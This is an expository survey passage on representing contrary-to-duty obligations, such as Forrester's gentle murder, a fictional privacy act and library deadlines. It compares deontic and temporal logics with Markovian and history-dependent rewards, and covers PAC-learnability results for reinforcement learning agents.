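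This works for adverbs, but it is hard to extend to the cottage with the dog, because a warning sign is not a property of a dog. Forrester thought that his puzzle ruled out a solution by scope, and suspected that the problem was weakening. Lou Goble later built a logic without weakening, in which O¬*k* and O*g* are consistent, but his logic also blocks some harmless inferences. *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan, 2000) gives the example of someone who ought to drive on the right and not kill Jones. That person surely ought not to kill Jones, but this inference is a case of weakening. According to Joaquin, logicians have not agreed on the right solution.

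### One act, one moment

Arabella's duties about the telephone call changed once she had missed her chance to buy a ticket. There is no such moment for Smith, because the murder that violates his first duty is the same act that ought to be gentle.

Until Smith acts, the best history still open is one in which he doesn't kill, so under Loewer and Belzer's rule he ought not to kill, gently or otherwise. Once he has killed, he can change neither the killing nor its manner. The rule counts everything unalterable as obligatory, so if the killing was brutal, it now "ought" to have been brutal. Under the rule, Smith therefore never has a duty to be gentle that he can still act on.

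Loewer and Belzer went on to treat Forrester's puzzle in their temporal logic. But van der Torre and Tan list this solution among those that use defeasible reasoning, in which further information can cancel a conclusion, so the solution does not rely on the time index alone.

### Ranking the worlds

Standard deontic logic divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones. Both kinds of killing are non-ideal, so nothing in the model makes one better than the other. Bengt Hansson's remedy, published in 1969, was to rank the worlds from best to worst. Let best(*q*) be the set of worlds where *q* is true and that no other such world outranks. Then

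$$O(p|q) \text{ is true exactly when } p \text{ is true in every world in } \text{best}(q).$$

Smith's story needs three worlds. In the best he does not kill, in the next he kills gently, and in the worst he kills brutally. Since he does not kill in the best world, O(¬*k*|⊤) is true and O(*k*|⊤) is false. Among the worlds where he kills, the gentle one is best, so O(*g*|*k*) is also true.

Weakening still holds in this logic, but it is harmless. From O(*g*|*k*) it yields only O(*k*|*k*), which is true of any *k*. Deriving an unconditional duty to kill from O(*k*|*k*) would require factual detachment, which fails here because Smith's killing Jones does not change which world is best overall.

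The logic also has to reject a rule called strengthening of the antecedent, which extends a duty to any more specific condition. Van der Torre and Tan show how that rule brings the contradiction back. Smith ought not to kill, so by weakening he ought not to kill gently. By strengthening, he ought not to kill gently *if he kills*, which conflicts with O(*g*|*k*). In Hansson's semantics the strengthening step fails, because in the best worlds where Smith kills, he kills gently.

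Losing the rule is inconvenient because it also lets us infer "Smith ought not to kill in the morning" from "Smith ought not to kill". With a ranking, we have to check the best morning worlds instead. Van der Torre and Tan's logic keeps both rules but fixes their order. A reasoner may strengthen conditions, where the duty can still be fulfilled, and then weaken duties, but may not strengthen conditions after weakening duties.

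### A reward as a ranking

A reward on actions gives us a ranking straight away. Put Smith in a single state with three actions, after which the episode ends:

| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| refrain | 0 |
| kill gently | −10 |
| kill brutally | −15 |

Refraining has the highest reward, and killing gently has a higher reward than the other way of killing. Both norms therefore hold in Hansson's sense, and the reward is Markovian. With one state and one step, each policy is a choice of action and each action is a complete history. So the reward expresses the norms in all three senses, because it makes the right policy optimal and ranks both the policies and the histories correctly.

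Claßen and Delgrande show how to calculate such a ranking from the norms. Their procedure starts with both rules, "don't murder" and "if you murder, do it gently", and gives rank 0 to any action that obeys both. It then keeps only the rules whose condition can't be met without breaking a rule. Nobody can murder while obeying "don't murder", so only the rule about gentleness remains. Gentle murder obeys that rule and gets rank 1, while brutal murder breaks it and gets rank 2. A planning program can then treat each action's rank as its "badness" and look for the plan with the lowest total. Apart from the missing discount factor, that is a Markovian reward with the sign reversed. For Chisholm's norms, they have to add a record of whether the agent has just told the neighbours, much like the remembered bit that solved the problem in the MDP.

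The procedure can't distinguish a duty that follows a violation from an ordinary exception. In another of Claßen and Delgrande's examples, one ought not to eat with one's hands, but one ought to eat pizza with one's hands. These rules have a similar structure to the gentle murder rules, so eating pizza by hand gets rank 1, which implies that one ought not to eat pizza at all. They acknowledge that this may be unwanted. A designer who writes the reward by hand can avoid it by giving 0 to eating pizza by hand and −10 to killing gently, but she has to know which rules are exceptions.

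Rewards also contain more information than a ranking. If no killing, a gentle killing and a brutal killing have rewards of 0, −10 and −15, then killing gently for certain is as good as a gamble with a one-third chance of no killing and a two-thirds chance of a brutal one, since $\tfrac{2}{3} \times (-15) = -10$. With rewards of 0, −1 and −2, the two options are equally good when the gamble has a one-half chance of a brutal killing. Forrester's norms don't determine which rewards are right, so the designer has to choose.

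### Preference networks

One can also express preferences without numbers. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) represents norms as a conditional preference network, or CP-net. The network has a variable for each feature of the world and a table for each variable that gives its preferred value, which may depend on the values of other variables. Each comparison is between worlds that differ in only one feature.

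Their example extends the cottage regulations. The mayor of a town of cat lovers forbids dogs. A house with a dog should have a fence, and a house without one should not. Leaving aside the other features, the tables yield three comparisons:

- With a dog, having a fence is better than having none.
- With a fence, having no dog is better than having one.
- Without a dog, having no fence is better than having one.

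Together these rank the four combinations, from best to worst, as neither dog nor fence, a fence alone, a dog with a fence, and a dog without one. The rewards of 0, −1, −2 and −3 in the earlier cottage example give the same order, with a sign in place of the fence. Calegari and colleagues prove that a consistent network exists for any set of norms made up of a duty, a further duty for those who comply, and the opposite of that further duty for those who don't.

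Forrester's case needs an extra line in the tables. "Gently" means nothing if Smith doesn't kill, but the network still contains two worlds without a killing, one marked gentle and one not. If the tables don't compare these two, no series of single changes leads from a gentle killing to the non-gentle world where Smith refrains, so the network doesn't rank that world above gentle killing. The extra line fixes this by making gentleness a matter of indifference when nobody dies.

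A network can distinguish indifference from the absence of any preference. The mayor's rules explicitly let people keep a cat or not, but don't mention bobcats. In the network, having a cat and not having one are equally good, while having a bobcat and not having one are incomparable. A reward gives every outcome a number, so the designer has to either treat having a bobcat and not having one as equally good or rank one above the other. However, comparing two rewards is trivial, whereas comparing two outcomes in a general network can be NP-complete. Smith faces no incomparable options, so in his case the reward preserves everything in the norms.

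### Attack first, then choose how

Now suppose that Smith acts in two steps. At the start he refrains, which ends the episode, or attacks. After attacking, he kills gently or brutally. Attacking costs 10, brutality costs another 5, and everything else is worth 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the four policies have these values:

| At the start | After an attack | Value from the start | Value after an attack |
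|---|---|---|---|
| refrain | gentle | 0 | 0 |
| refrain | brutal | 0 | −5 |
| attack | gentle | −10 | 0 |
| attack | brutal | −14.5 | −5 |

Smith never attacks under either of the first two policies. They differ only in whether he would be gentle or brutal if he did. Both therefore produce the same history and earn the same return from the start state.

Neither changing the reward values nor adding memory can break the tie. The value of a policy is an average of total rewards over the histories it produces, even when the reward depends on the whole history, so two policies that produce the same histories with the same probabilities get the same value. One remembered bit was enough for Chisholm's Jones because his four policies produced four different histories. The two Smiths produce the same histories, so memory can't distinguish them.

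Abel and colleagues use this structure as the simpler of their two examples of a task that no Markovian reward can express. There are two states and two actions, and the only acceptable policy uses the second action in the left state and the first action in the right state. An agent that follows this policy never reaches the right state, so the policy that uses the second action in both states has the same value. Abel and colleagues consider this example less interesting than the either-or task and note that an axiom from earlier work by Silviu Pitis rules out such preferences. They also include the use of values from the start state among the assumptions that future work should relax.

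Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) go further in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and argue that the preference is not a proper goal as they define one. They examine Richard Sutton's hypothesis that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. They define a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between probability distributions over histories. They assume that one policy is at least as good as another exactly when, from some length of history onwards, the distribution it produces is at least as good. The two Smiths produce the same distribution at every length, so preferring one to the other violates this assumption.

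The either-or task fails for a different reason. The better second action depends on which action came first. Bowling and colleagues, who let the discount factor vary with the step, prove that a Markovian reward requires an axiom that rules this out. Under that axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the preference between them but may not reverse it. If a designer's preferences violate only that axiom, a reward over whole histories can still represent them, by making the reward at each step equal to the change in how good the history is so far. Even that reward does not help with the two Smiths.

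The reward can still express "if you kill, kill gently" in Hansson's sense, because it ranks Smith's three histories correctly, with 0 for refraining, −10 for a gentle killing and −14.5 for a brutal one. The best history that contains a killing is a gentle one, so O(*g*|*k*) is true. But the value from the start leaves out Smith's disposition, meaning what he would do in a situation he never reaches.

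### Reaching the state after the violation

Dispositions matter in practice because a designer may be wrong about which situations the agent will encounter. One repair, used by the Vienna researchers, is to require the policy to be optimal from every state. After an attack, gentleness is worth 0 and brutality −5, so Smith meets this requirement only if he refrains from attacking and would be gentle if he did attack. Every finite MDP with discounting has a policy that is optimal from every state, so a designer can always impose this requirement in such an MDP.

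The other repair is to make the state after an attack reachable, the same repair that separated the steady driver from the yielding one. Suppose that Smith's attempt to refrain fails one time in a hundred, and that the resulting attack carries the usual penalty of 10. The value from the start is now $0.01 \times (-10) = -0.1$ for the gentle Smith and $0.01 \times (-14.5) = -0.145$ for the brutal one. This difference of $0.045$ shrinks with the chance of failure. Starting one episode in ten directly after an attack gives a larger difference of $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$.

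The definition of optimality is not enough by itself for an agent that learns from experience. Q-learning keeps an estimate for each action in each state and updates it only when the agent takes that action there. If Smith never attacks during training, he never receives the rewards that correctly distinguish gentleness from brutality, so his estimates for both stay at their initial values. If those values are equal, his choice between them is arbitrary.

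Learning agents usually explore by acting at random some of the time. Suppose Smith has already learned to refrain but picks at random between his two actions in 10 per cent of his decisions. He then attacks in about 5 per cent of episodes, or 50 times in 1,000. In about 5 per cent of those attacks, he goes on to try the action he currently thinks is worse, which happens only two or three times in the 1,000 episodes. He gets far more practice at refraining than at deciding what to do after he attacks, and once he stops exploring, he gets no more practice at that second decision.

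Testing has the same problem. A tester who watches only ordinary episodes can't tell the two Smiths apart, however many she watches. She has to put Smith in the state after an attack and see what he does. This is easy in a simulator, where starting episodes in that state also gives the agent the practice it otherwise misses in training. Outside a simulator, nobody would let an agent attack people in order to train or test it.

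### A penalty is a price

So far, Smith has had nothing to gain by killing Jones. Suppose someone pays him to do it, and the payment is worth 12. In the one-step version, a gentle killing now earns $12 - 10 = 2$, a brutal one earns $12 - 15 = -3$, and refraining still earns 0, so Smith's optimal policy is to kill Jones gently.

The duty to be gentle survives because the payment is the same for both kinds of killing and cancels when we compare them. The duty not to kill is gone because a gentle killing now has the highest total reward. Someone might object that the original reward never expressed a prohibition, since a prohibition on murder doesn't mean "don't kill unless it is worth more than 10 to you". The reward only set a penalty of 10 for killing, so Smith stayed within the law only while nobody offered more.

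The obvious reply is to raise the penalty above anything Smith could gain. With penalties of 20 and 25, a paid killing earns −8 or −13, and refraining is best again. In an MDP with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, a large enough penalty always exists because the total an agent can earn is also bounded. If no step can earn more than 1, for example, the total is at most 10 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$. This is a good answer if the environment is known and "express" refers to optimal policies, because a penalty larger than any possible gain has the same effect on behaviour as a ban.

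But the designer has to know the largest available gain. If Smith moves to a town where the payment is 30, penalties of 20 and 25 are too low again, although the norm is the same in both towns.

Risk is a further problem, because with any finite penalty Smith will accept some chance of killing someone for a reward of 12. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and he can earn 12 from a job that might kill a bystander. He takes the job whenever the chance of a death is below 1.2 per cent, because the expected penalty is then less than 12. Raising the penalty to 1,000,000 lowers the threshold to 0.0012 per cent, but that may be too cautious, since a person who refused every activity with a one-in-50,000 chance of killing someone might never drive a car.

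This follows from using a single number for everything. Bowling and colleagues list continuity among the axioms that any expected reward must satisfy. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Suppose A is earning 12 without killing anyone, B is earning nothing without killing anyone, and C is killing someone. For a person who would accept no risk of killing for money, every gamble with any chance of C is worse than B, so no such gamble exists and no finite penalty represents her preferences. As Bowling and colleagues note, Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions instead of one. One can then compare options by killings first and use earnings only to break ties, which is called a lexicographic ordering.

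A single reward can't express a limit on the probability of killing either. Suppose that Smith wants to earn as much as possible but must keep the chance of killing at or below 10 per cent. Refraining, which earns nothing, is then better than a certain killing that earns 12, because the killing breaks the limit. Now suppose that whichever option Smith picks has only a 10 per cent chance of happening, and that Smith otherwise refrains. The option with the killing now stays within the limit and earns 1.2 on average, so it is better. An agent that maximises an expected reward can't reverse its preference like this, because mixing both options with the same alternative in the same proportions never changes which has the higher expectation. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example to show that maximising one reward under a constraint on another can violate their axioms.

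Raising the penalty for killing also doesn't enforce the duty to be gentle. Suppose that brutality is quicker and saves Smith an effort worth 6. If the penalty is 10 for a gentle murder and 15 for a brutal one, a killer does better to be brutal, since $-15 + 6 = -9$, which is better than $-10$. With penalties of 1,000,010 and 1,000,015, Smith is far less likely to kill, but if he does, he still does better to be brutal. To change that, the designer has to widen the gap between the two penalties to more than 6.

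## Illegally collected data: a duty that depends on how the situation arose

After Smith attacks Jones, the state shows the attack, but other violations leave no trace in it. A company with personal data on its disk may have collected the data lawfully or unlawfully, and what the company should do with the data depends on how it was collected.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, built a legal example around a duty of this kind. It is a fictional Privacy Act, based on Australian privacy law, with three sections:

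1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Section 1 contains the primary obligation, and section 2 specifies what to do after violating it. The duty to destroy the data arises because the data was collected illegally. A company that collected the same data under a court order need not destroy it, and may have to preserve it.

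Destroying the data also makes amends for collecting it. Governatori calls such a duty compensatory, because a company that breaks section 1 and then destroys the data unread is still within the law, although it would have done better not to collect anything. Forrester's norms are not compensatory because, as Neufeld and colleagues point out, a duty to kill gently should not permit murder.

Suppose that a company without a court order collects personal and medical data at the same time, realises its mistake, and destroys the personal data unread. Governatori argues that the company has still broken the law. Destroying the personal data excuses its illegal collection but does not make that collection permitted. Because the company never had permission to collect personal data, the ban on collecting medical data applied to it. He put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including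 judges and law professors, and all of them agreed.

### A translation with the wrong verdicts

Governatori then tried to derive this verdict in LTL. Let *order* mean that a court order is in force, *collect* mean that the company collects personal data, *medical* mean that it collects medical data, and *destroy* mean that it destroys illegally collected personal data without reading it.

An obvious translation of "you must not collect" is "you never collect", or G ¬*collect*. Deontic logicians usually define a permission as the absence of a prohibition, and the negation of G ¬*collect* is F *collect*. A permission to collect therefore becomes "the company will eventually collect". Governatori admits that this is naive, but he considers it the natural choice if G stands for prohibition. His first attempt was:

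- G ¬*collect*, and (G ¬*collect* ∧ *collect*) → G *destroy*
- *order* → F *collect*
- G ¬*medical*
- F *collect* → F *medical*

If there is a court order, the second line implies F *collect*, which contradicts the first line. The fourth line then implies F *medical*, which contradicts the third. The duty to destroy the data never applies, because its condition requires the company both to collect now and never to collect from now on. Unlike a prohibition, which remains in force when someone violates it, an "always" formula is false if it has any exception.

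Governatori repaired this by writing the exceptions into the conditions and adding an operator for compensation, ⊗. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some step and ψ holds at that step or a later one. The revised norms avoid the contradictions, but each of them gives a wrong verdict somewhere:

| Norm | Formula | A history it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | ¬*order* → (¬*collect* ⊗ *destroy*) | A company gets a court order tomorrow, then collects data and keeps it. N1 is false today. |
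| N2 | *order* → F *collect* | A company with a court order decides not to collect anything. N2 is false. |
| N3 | G ¬*collect* → G ¬*medical* | A company illegally collects both kinds of data. N3 is true. |
| N4 | F *collect* → F *medical* | A company with a court order collects only personal data. N4 is false. |

Governatori's paradox comes from N3. In his example there is never a court order, the company collects both kinds of data at step 1, and it destroys the personal data at step 2. N1 is true because the company destroys the personal data after collecting it, and N2 is true because there is no order. The company collects personal data at step 1, which makes N3's condition false, so N3 is true whether or not the company also collects medical data. N4 is true because the company collects both kinds of data. All four formulas are true at every step, so the history counts as compliant.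 In effect, the company has escaped the ban on collecting medical data by also breaking the ban on collecting personal data.

Governatori traces the paradox to how many logics treat permission, and says it also arises in standard deontic logic. If a compensated violation still counts as legal, and an act is permitted whenever it occurs in at least one legal situation, then collecting personal data without a court order is permitted. Section 3 then also permits collecting medical data. Hansson's ranking of worlds avoids this conclusion if permission depends only on the best worlds. In the best worlds without a court order, nobody collects personal data, so collecting it is not permitted, even though the company can make amends.

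### Describing histories instead of stating rules

In reply, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, argued that the fault lay in this translation and not in LTL. Permission to collect data doesn't mean that anyone will collect it. Instead of translating each norm, they wrote a formula for each kind of history:

| Kind of history | Formula |
|---|---|
| fully compliant | G(*order* ∨ (¬*order* ∧ ¬*collect* ∧ ¬*medical*)) |
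| weakly compliant | F(¬*order* ∧ *collect*) ∧ G((¬*order* ∧ *collect*) → F *destroy*) ∧ G(¬*order* → ¬*medical*) |
| violating | F(¬*order* ∧ (*medical* ∨ (*collect* ∧ ¬F *destroy*))) |

A history is fully compliant if the company never collects either kind of data without an order. It is weakly compliant if the company collects personal data without an order but destroys it afterwards every time, and never collects medical data without an order. All other histories are violating, so every history satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. Governatori's example is violating because the company collects medical data without an order at step 1. The formulas also classify the four histories in the previous table correctly. For example, a company that gets an order tomorrow may collect data tomorrow, because the formulas check for an order at the moment of collection.

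Governatori had anticipated this approach and thought it useless. He argued that someone first has to work out which histories comply, and that doing so already completes the legal reasoning. In the doctoral thesis *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) explains the dispute as a disagreement about what it means to represent a norm. Governatori wants to write norms as rules, while Alechina and colleagues want to describe the behaviour that complies with them.

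Governatori's objection has some force. Section 3 of the Act refers to permission to collect personal data, but the three formulas mention only a court order, because whoever wrote them had already worked out that the two amount to the same thing. To allow collection with the person's consent as well, parliament would only have to amend section 1, but someone would have to rework all three formulas.

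Neufeld and colleagues automated part of this work. Their algorithm takes norms written as rules in a deontic logic, uses a theorem prover to check every combination of state labels against them, and outputs an LTL formula that excludes the combinations that violate them. The number of combinations doubles with each label, but the algorithm needs to run only once, before training. But when the norms include a contrary-to-duty obligation, the formula describes only full compliance, so it would omit the company's duty to destroy the data.

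They also split the original question into whether LTL can have an operator that means "obligatory" and whether an LTL formula can be true of exactly the compliant histories. Their proof that no LTL formula can express an obligation rules out the operator, but a compliance specification does describe the compliant histories.

The proof relies on the fact that nobody can violate a permission, and uses no facts about time. It works for any logic with ordinary negation if a norm has to be true of exactly the histories that comply with it. That requirement causes the problem, because truth and compliance behave differently under negation. A history can comply with both a prohibition and the corresponding permission, although the two can't be in force together. Governatori was therefore right that G does not mean "obligatory", and no other operator would have helped. Alechina and colleagues were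 right that LTL can still distinguish compliant histories from non-compliant ones. This is more useful for a reinforcement learner, since a reward also has to distinguish good histories from bad ones.

### One state, two origins

Suppose a software agent handles data for a company. Half the time, a court order requires the agent to collect some personal data and read it for the court. Otherwise, the agent should not collect the data. But the software is faulty, so when the agent chooses not to collect the data, there is a 20 per cent chance that it does so anyway. Whenever the company ends up with data, the next state is "data held". There the agent either reads the data or destroys it, and the episode ends.

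The first section of the Act is easy to express with a Markovian penalty for collecting data without an order, because the state at the moment of collection shows whether there is one. A penalty for collecting medical data without an order is also Markovian, although that rule caused the paradox in LTL. The duty to destroy the data is harder to express.

If the agent collected the data under an order, reading should be better than destroying, so

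$$R(\text{held}, \text{read}) > R(\text{held}, \text{destroy}).$$

If the agent collected the data without an order, destroying should be better, so

$$R(\text{held}, \text{destroy}) > R(\text{held}, \text{read}).$$

No Markovian reward over these states satisfies both inequalities. Rewards earned before the agent reaches "data held" don't help, because they are the same whether it then reads or destroys the data.

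Changing the reward alone would not solve the problem, because a policy whose only input is "data held" must also treat lawful and unlawful data alike. If it reads with probability $x$, it acts correctly with probability $x$ on lawful data and $1 - x$ on unlawful data, and these cannot both be 1. Chisholm's Jones, by contrast, could satisfy all his norms without remembering anything, by telling his neighbours and then going.

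If the software never failed, the agent would not need a memory either. It would hold data only under a court order, so always reading the data would be correct. The problem arises because the agent can reach the same state with or without a violation.

### Giving the memory to both the reward and the agent

The solution is to add one bit that records whether there was an order when the agent collected the data. The bit splits "data held" into two states. Suppose that reading the data is always worth 1 to the company, that the penalty for having collected it illegally is 2, and that there is a further penalty of 4 for reading illegal data. For simplicity, the agent receives all these rewards in the second step:

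| State | Read | Destroy |
|---|---|---|
| held lawfully | 1 | 0 |
| held unlawfully | 1 − 2 − 4 = −5 | −2 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, collecting the data lawfully and reading it earns 0.9 in total, and collecting nothing earns 0. Collecting the data illegally and destroying it earns −1.8, while collecting it illegally and reading it earns −4.5. The fully compliant histories therefore rank above the weakly compliant one, which ranks above the violating one.

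The agent also has a reason not to collect data illegally on purpose. If it refrains, it gets $0.2 \times (-1.8) = -0.36$ on average because of the faulty software, compared with −1.8 if it collects deliberately. An immediate penalty of 3 for collecting medical data without an order represents section 3. The company in Governatori's example then gets $-3 - 1.8 = -4.8$, and destroying the personal data does not cancel the penalty of 3.

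A large enough benefit can still outweigh these penalties, as it could for Smith. If reading the data were worth more than 4 to the company, the agent would do better to read illegal data than to destroy it.

The reward must depend on the bit, and the agent must be able to see it. Suppose the reward depends on the bit but the agent can't see it. If the agent collects only when it has an order or the software fails, five out of six sets of data it holds are lawful. Reading then earns $\tfrac{5}{6} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times (-5) = 0$ on average, and destroying earns $\tfrac{1}{6} \times (-2) \approx -0.33$, so the agent learns to read everything, including the illegal data. If instead the agent can see the bit but the reward is 1 for reading and 0 for destroying in both states, the agent can tell the two cases apart but has no reason to treat them differently.

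The bit can be stored outside the agent. If the company stored the court order's number with the data, the origin would be part of the state.

### "Eventually" and "until"

So far, the agent has had to decide immediately what to do with the data, but in the formulas for the three kinds of history, the company only has to destroy it eventually. Alechina and colleagues say in a footnote that it might be better to require that nobody read the data before the company destroys it, and that a real law would set a time limit.

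These versions of the duty differ in when a violation can be detected. The table also includes "weak until" (W), which is like "until" except that the second event doesn't have to happen.

| Duty | The company reads the data on day 3 | The company keeps the data unread forever |
|---|---|---|
| F *destroyed* | can still comply by destroying it later | violates, but on no particular day |
| ¬*read* U *destroyed* | violates on day 3 | violates, but on no particular day |
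| ¬*read* W *destroyed* | violates on day 3 | complies |
| destroyed unread within 30 days | violates on day 3 | violates when day 30 ends |

No finite history violates F *destroyed*, because the company might still destroy the data tomorrow, however long it has kept them. There is therefore no moment at which to impose a penalty.

A designer could try to require that the agent eventually destroy the data, and use the reward only to penalize effort. Suppose that destroying the data gives a reward of −1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted return is −1 if the agent destroys the data now, about −0.35 if it waits ten steps, and about −0.005 if it waits fifty. Any finite delay complies with the duty, but waiting longer always gives a higher return. Only an agent that never destroys the data gets the highest possible return, 0, and that agent violates the duty, so there is no best compliant policy.

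Penalizing the agent for each step that it holds the data removes the incentive to wait. If the penalty per step is $h$, waiting one step and then destroying the data gives a total penalty of $h + 0.9$, compared with 1 for destroying it immediately, so any $h$ above 0.1 is enough. But the duty is now to destroy the data at once, which is stricter than a duty to destroy it eventually.

Even a large reward for destroying the data can lead the agent to choose the wrong method. Suppose a quick method works immediately with probability 0.9 but otherwise leaves a copy that nobody can ever delete. A slow method has a 1 per cent chance of finishing at each step, so it is certain to succeed eventually. If destruction earns 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the quick method is worth 0.9 and the slow one about 0.09, so the agent picks the quick method even though the slow one is more likely to fulfil the duty.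 With $\gamma = 0.999$, the slow method is worth about 0.91 and the agent picks it. But if the slow method's chance of finishing is only 0.1 per cent per step, its value falls to about 0.5 and the agent picks the quick method again.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that this problem has no general solution. They showed that in a small environment where the goal is to eventually reach a certain state, every discounted reward makes the wrong policy optimal for some transition probabilities. This is true even if the reward depends on the whole history, so no amount of memory helps a designer who doesn't know the probabilities.

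The long-run average reward per step works better here because delay doesn't reduce it. Alur and colleagues use a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent reaches the goal. In the example, the average is 1 if the agent ever destroys the data and 0 if it never does, so a policy's expected average equals its probability of fulfilling the duty.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to every LTL formula, again with a finite memory, and proves that a Markovian average reward is not enough. In its example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. After a successful visit, the car stays in its starting place forever, so its long-run average is the reward for staying there. A car that never visits the station has the same average, so the reward needs a memory that counts visits.

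### Learning without a deadline

An agent also has to learn which actions fulfil its duty. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied when a learner is guaranteed to succeed after limited training. Their standard, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, requires the learner to find, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The amount of training needed may depend on $\delta$, $\varepsilon$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

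They proved that a learner can meet this standard for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true. This rules out F *destroyed* and both versions of "until", because however many steps have passed, a company that has neither read nor destroyed the data could still do either.

Their main example has two possible environments and translates easily to the data company. The agent has two commands. Each time they are used, one destroys the data with probability $p$, and the other publishes it with probability $p$, after which it can no longer be destroyed. Otherwise, the commands do nothing. The agent doesn't know which command is which. Repeating the right one is certain to destroy the data eventually, and repeating the wrong one is certain to publish it.

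Until one of the commands has an effect, the agent can only guess. The chance of seeing an effect within $N$ attempts is at most $1 - (1-p)^N$, and from this Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the practice needed:

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, this is 16 attempts if $p$ is 0.1, about 1,600 if $p$ is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ can be as small as we like, no fixed amount of practice is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms and found that the algorithms needed more practice as they made $p$ smaller.

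A discounted reward avoids this result, but only because it gives little weight to distant events. Suppose again that destroying the data earns 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.001$. The right command is worth only about 0.01, and the wrong one 0. An agent guaranteed to come within 0.05 of the best value could therefore choose either command, even though the right one always destroys the data eventually and the wrong one never does.

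Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) later turned this observation into a general condition in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. An objective is PAC-learnable if, for any margin of error, any two histories that match for long enough at the start have scores within that margin of each other. Discounted reward machines meet this condition, so a discounted reward remains PAC-learnable when a remembered bit is added.

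Other researchers kept the LTL formula and gave the learner more information. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, argue that the numbers of states and actions are a poor measure of how hard an environment is. Their algorithm also takes the recurrence time, which measures how long the agent's long-run behaviour takes to appear. With this number, a polynomial amount of practice is enough. In the example with two commands, the recurrence time grows as $p$ shrinks, so the designer has to know roughly how rare the important events are.

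Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, replace that knowledge with a guess. At stage $k$, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least $1/2^k$, and practises enough to learn well if that is true. As $k$ grows, the assumption eventually becomes true. They prove that, with probability 1, there is a stage after which the algorithm produces only optimal policies. But that stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so the company can't tell from the stage number whether its agent is already using the right command.

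A deadline makes PAC learning possible for any one set of data. If the company has to destroy the data unread within 30 days, whether it complied is settled by day 30. A command that works only once in a million attempts no longer matters much, because it is very unlikely to work before the deadline. If the company operates indefinitely and has to meet the deadline for every set of data it collects illegally, the duty is open-ended again, because the company could always miss the next deadline.

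## The overdue library book: deadlines, fines and reward machines

A missed deadline usually brings new duties, often with deadlines of their own. An invented library has these rules:

- A borrower must return a book by the end of day 3.
- A borrower who misses that deadline must pay a fine by the end of day 5, and must still return the book.
- A borrower who doesn't pay the fine in time may not borrow again for a year.

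Returning the book by day 3 is the primary obligation. The other duties are contrary-to-duty obligations, and the ban on borrowing applies only after two violations.

If the state records only whether the borrower has the book, no Markovian reward can express these rules, because still having the book at closing time is allowed on day 2 and a violation on day 3. Adding the date to the state isn't enough either. When the book is back in the library on day 5, the borrower owes a fine if she returned it on day 4 but not if she returned it on day 3. As Alechina, Dastani and Logan point out in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, whether a state violates a norm with a deadline depends on the path that led to it.

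### Kinds of deadline

Earlier logics of deadlines, such as Broersen and colleagues' (2004), combined temporal logic with deontic logic and treated a deadline as an obligation to do something before a certain point. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, object that this leaves open what happens after the deadline. A customer who misses the deadline for an invoice still has to pay it, but the obligation to deliver a wedding cake ends once the wedding is over.

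They classify deadlines by four features:

- The rule may be an obligation or a permission, such as the right to return a product within 30 days.
- It may concern achievement, where something has to happen at least once before the deadline, or maintenance, where something has to remain true until the deadline. Keeping a positive bank balance for 30 days is a maintenance obligation.
- Breaking the rule may or may not bring an explicit sanction.
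- The duty may or may not persist after the deadline.

Nine of the 16 combinations make sense. A maintenance obligation can't persist after its deadline, for example, because the deadline is when it ends. *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement* checks the classification against a case study.

Neufeld and colleagues add punctual obligations, which apply at the moment their condition is true, like the driver's duty to slow down. They give each kind of obligation a violation specification, in which α is what the norm requires, β is the event or condition that triggers it, and δ is the deadline.

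| Kind | Violation specification | Library example |
|---|---|---|
| punctual | F(β ∧ ¬α) | whenever the book is overdue, it should be back |
| achievement | F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | after borrowing a book, return it before day 4 |
| maintenance | F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | after failing to pay a fine, don't borrow until the year is over |

Under the achievement formula, a book returned at the same step as the deadline is late, but under Alechina and colleagues' definition it is on time, because the duty is violated only if it is still unfulfilled when the deadline arrives. For borrowers to have all of day 3, δ in the table's formula has to be the start of day 4.

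Governatori and colleagues build each deadline from several small rules. For the library book, one rule would create an obligation with no end date when someone borrows the book. Another would end the obligation when the borrower returns the book, and a third would signal a violation if the obligation is still in force when the deadline passes. For the wedding cake, only the first rule changes, because the obligation ends at the wedding. A sanction is a further rule that turns a violation into a new obligation, which can have its own deadline and sanction.

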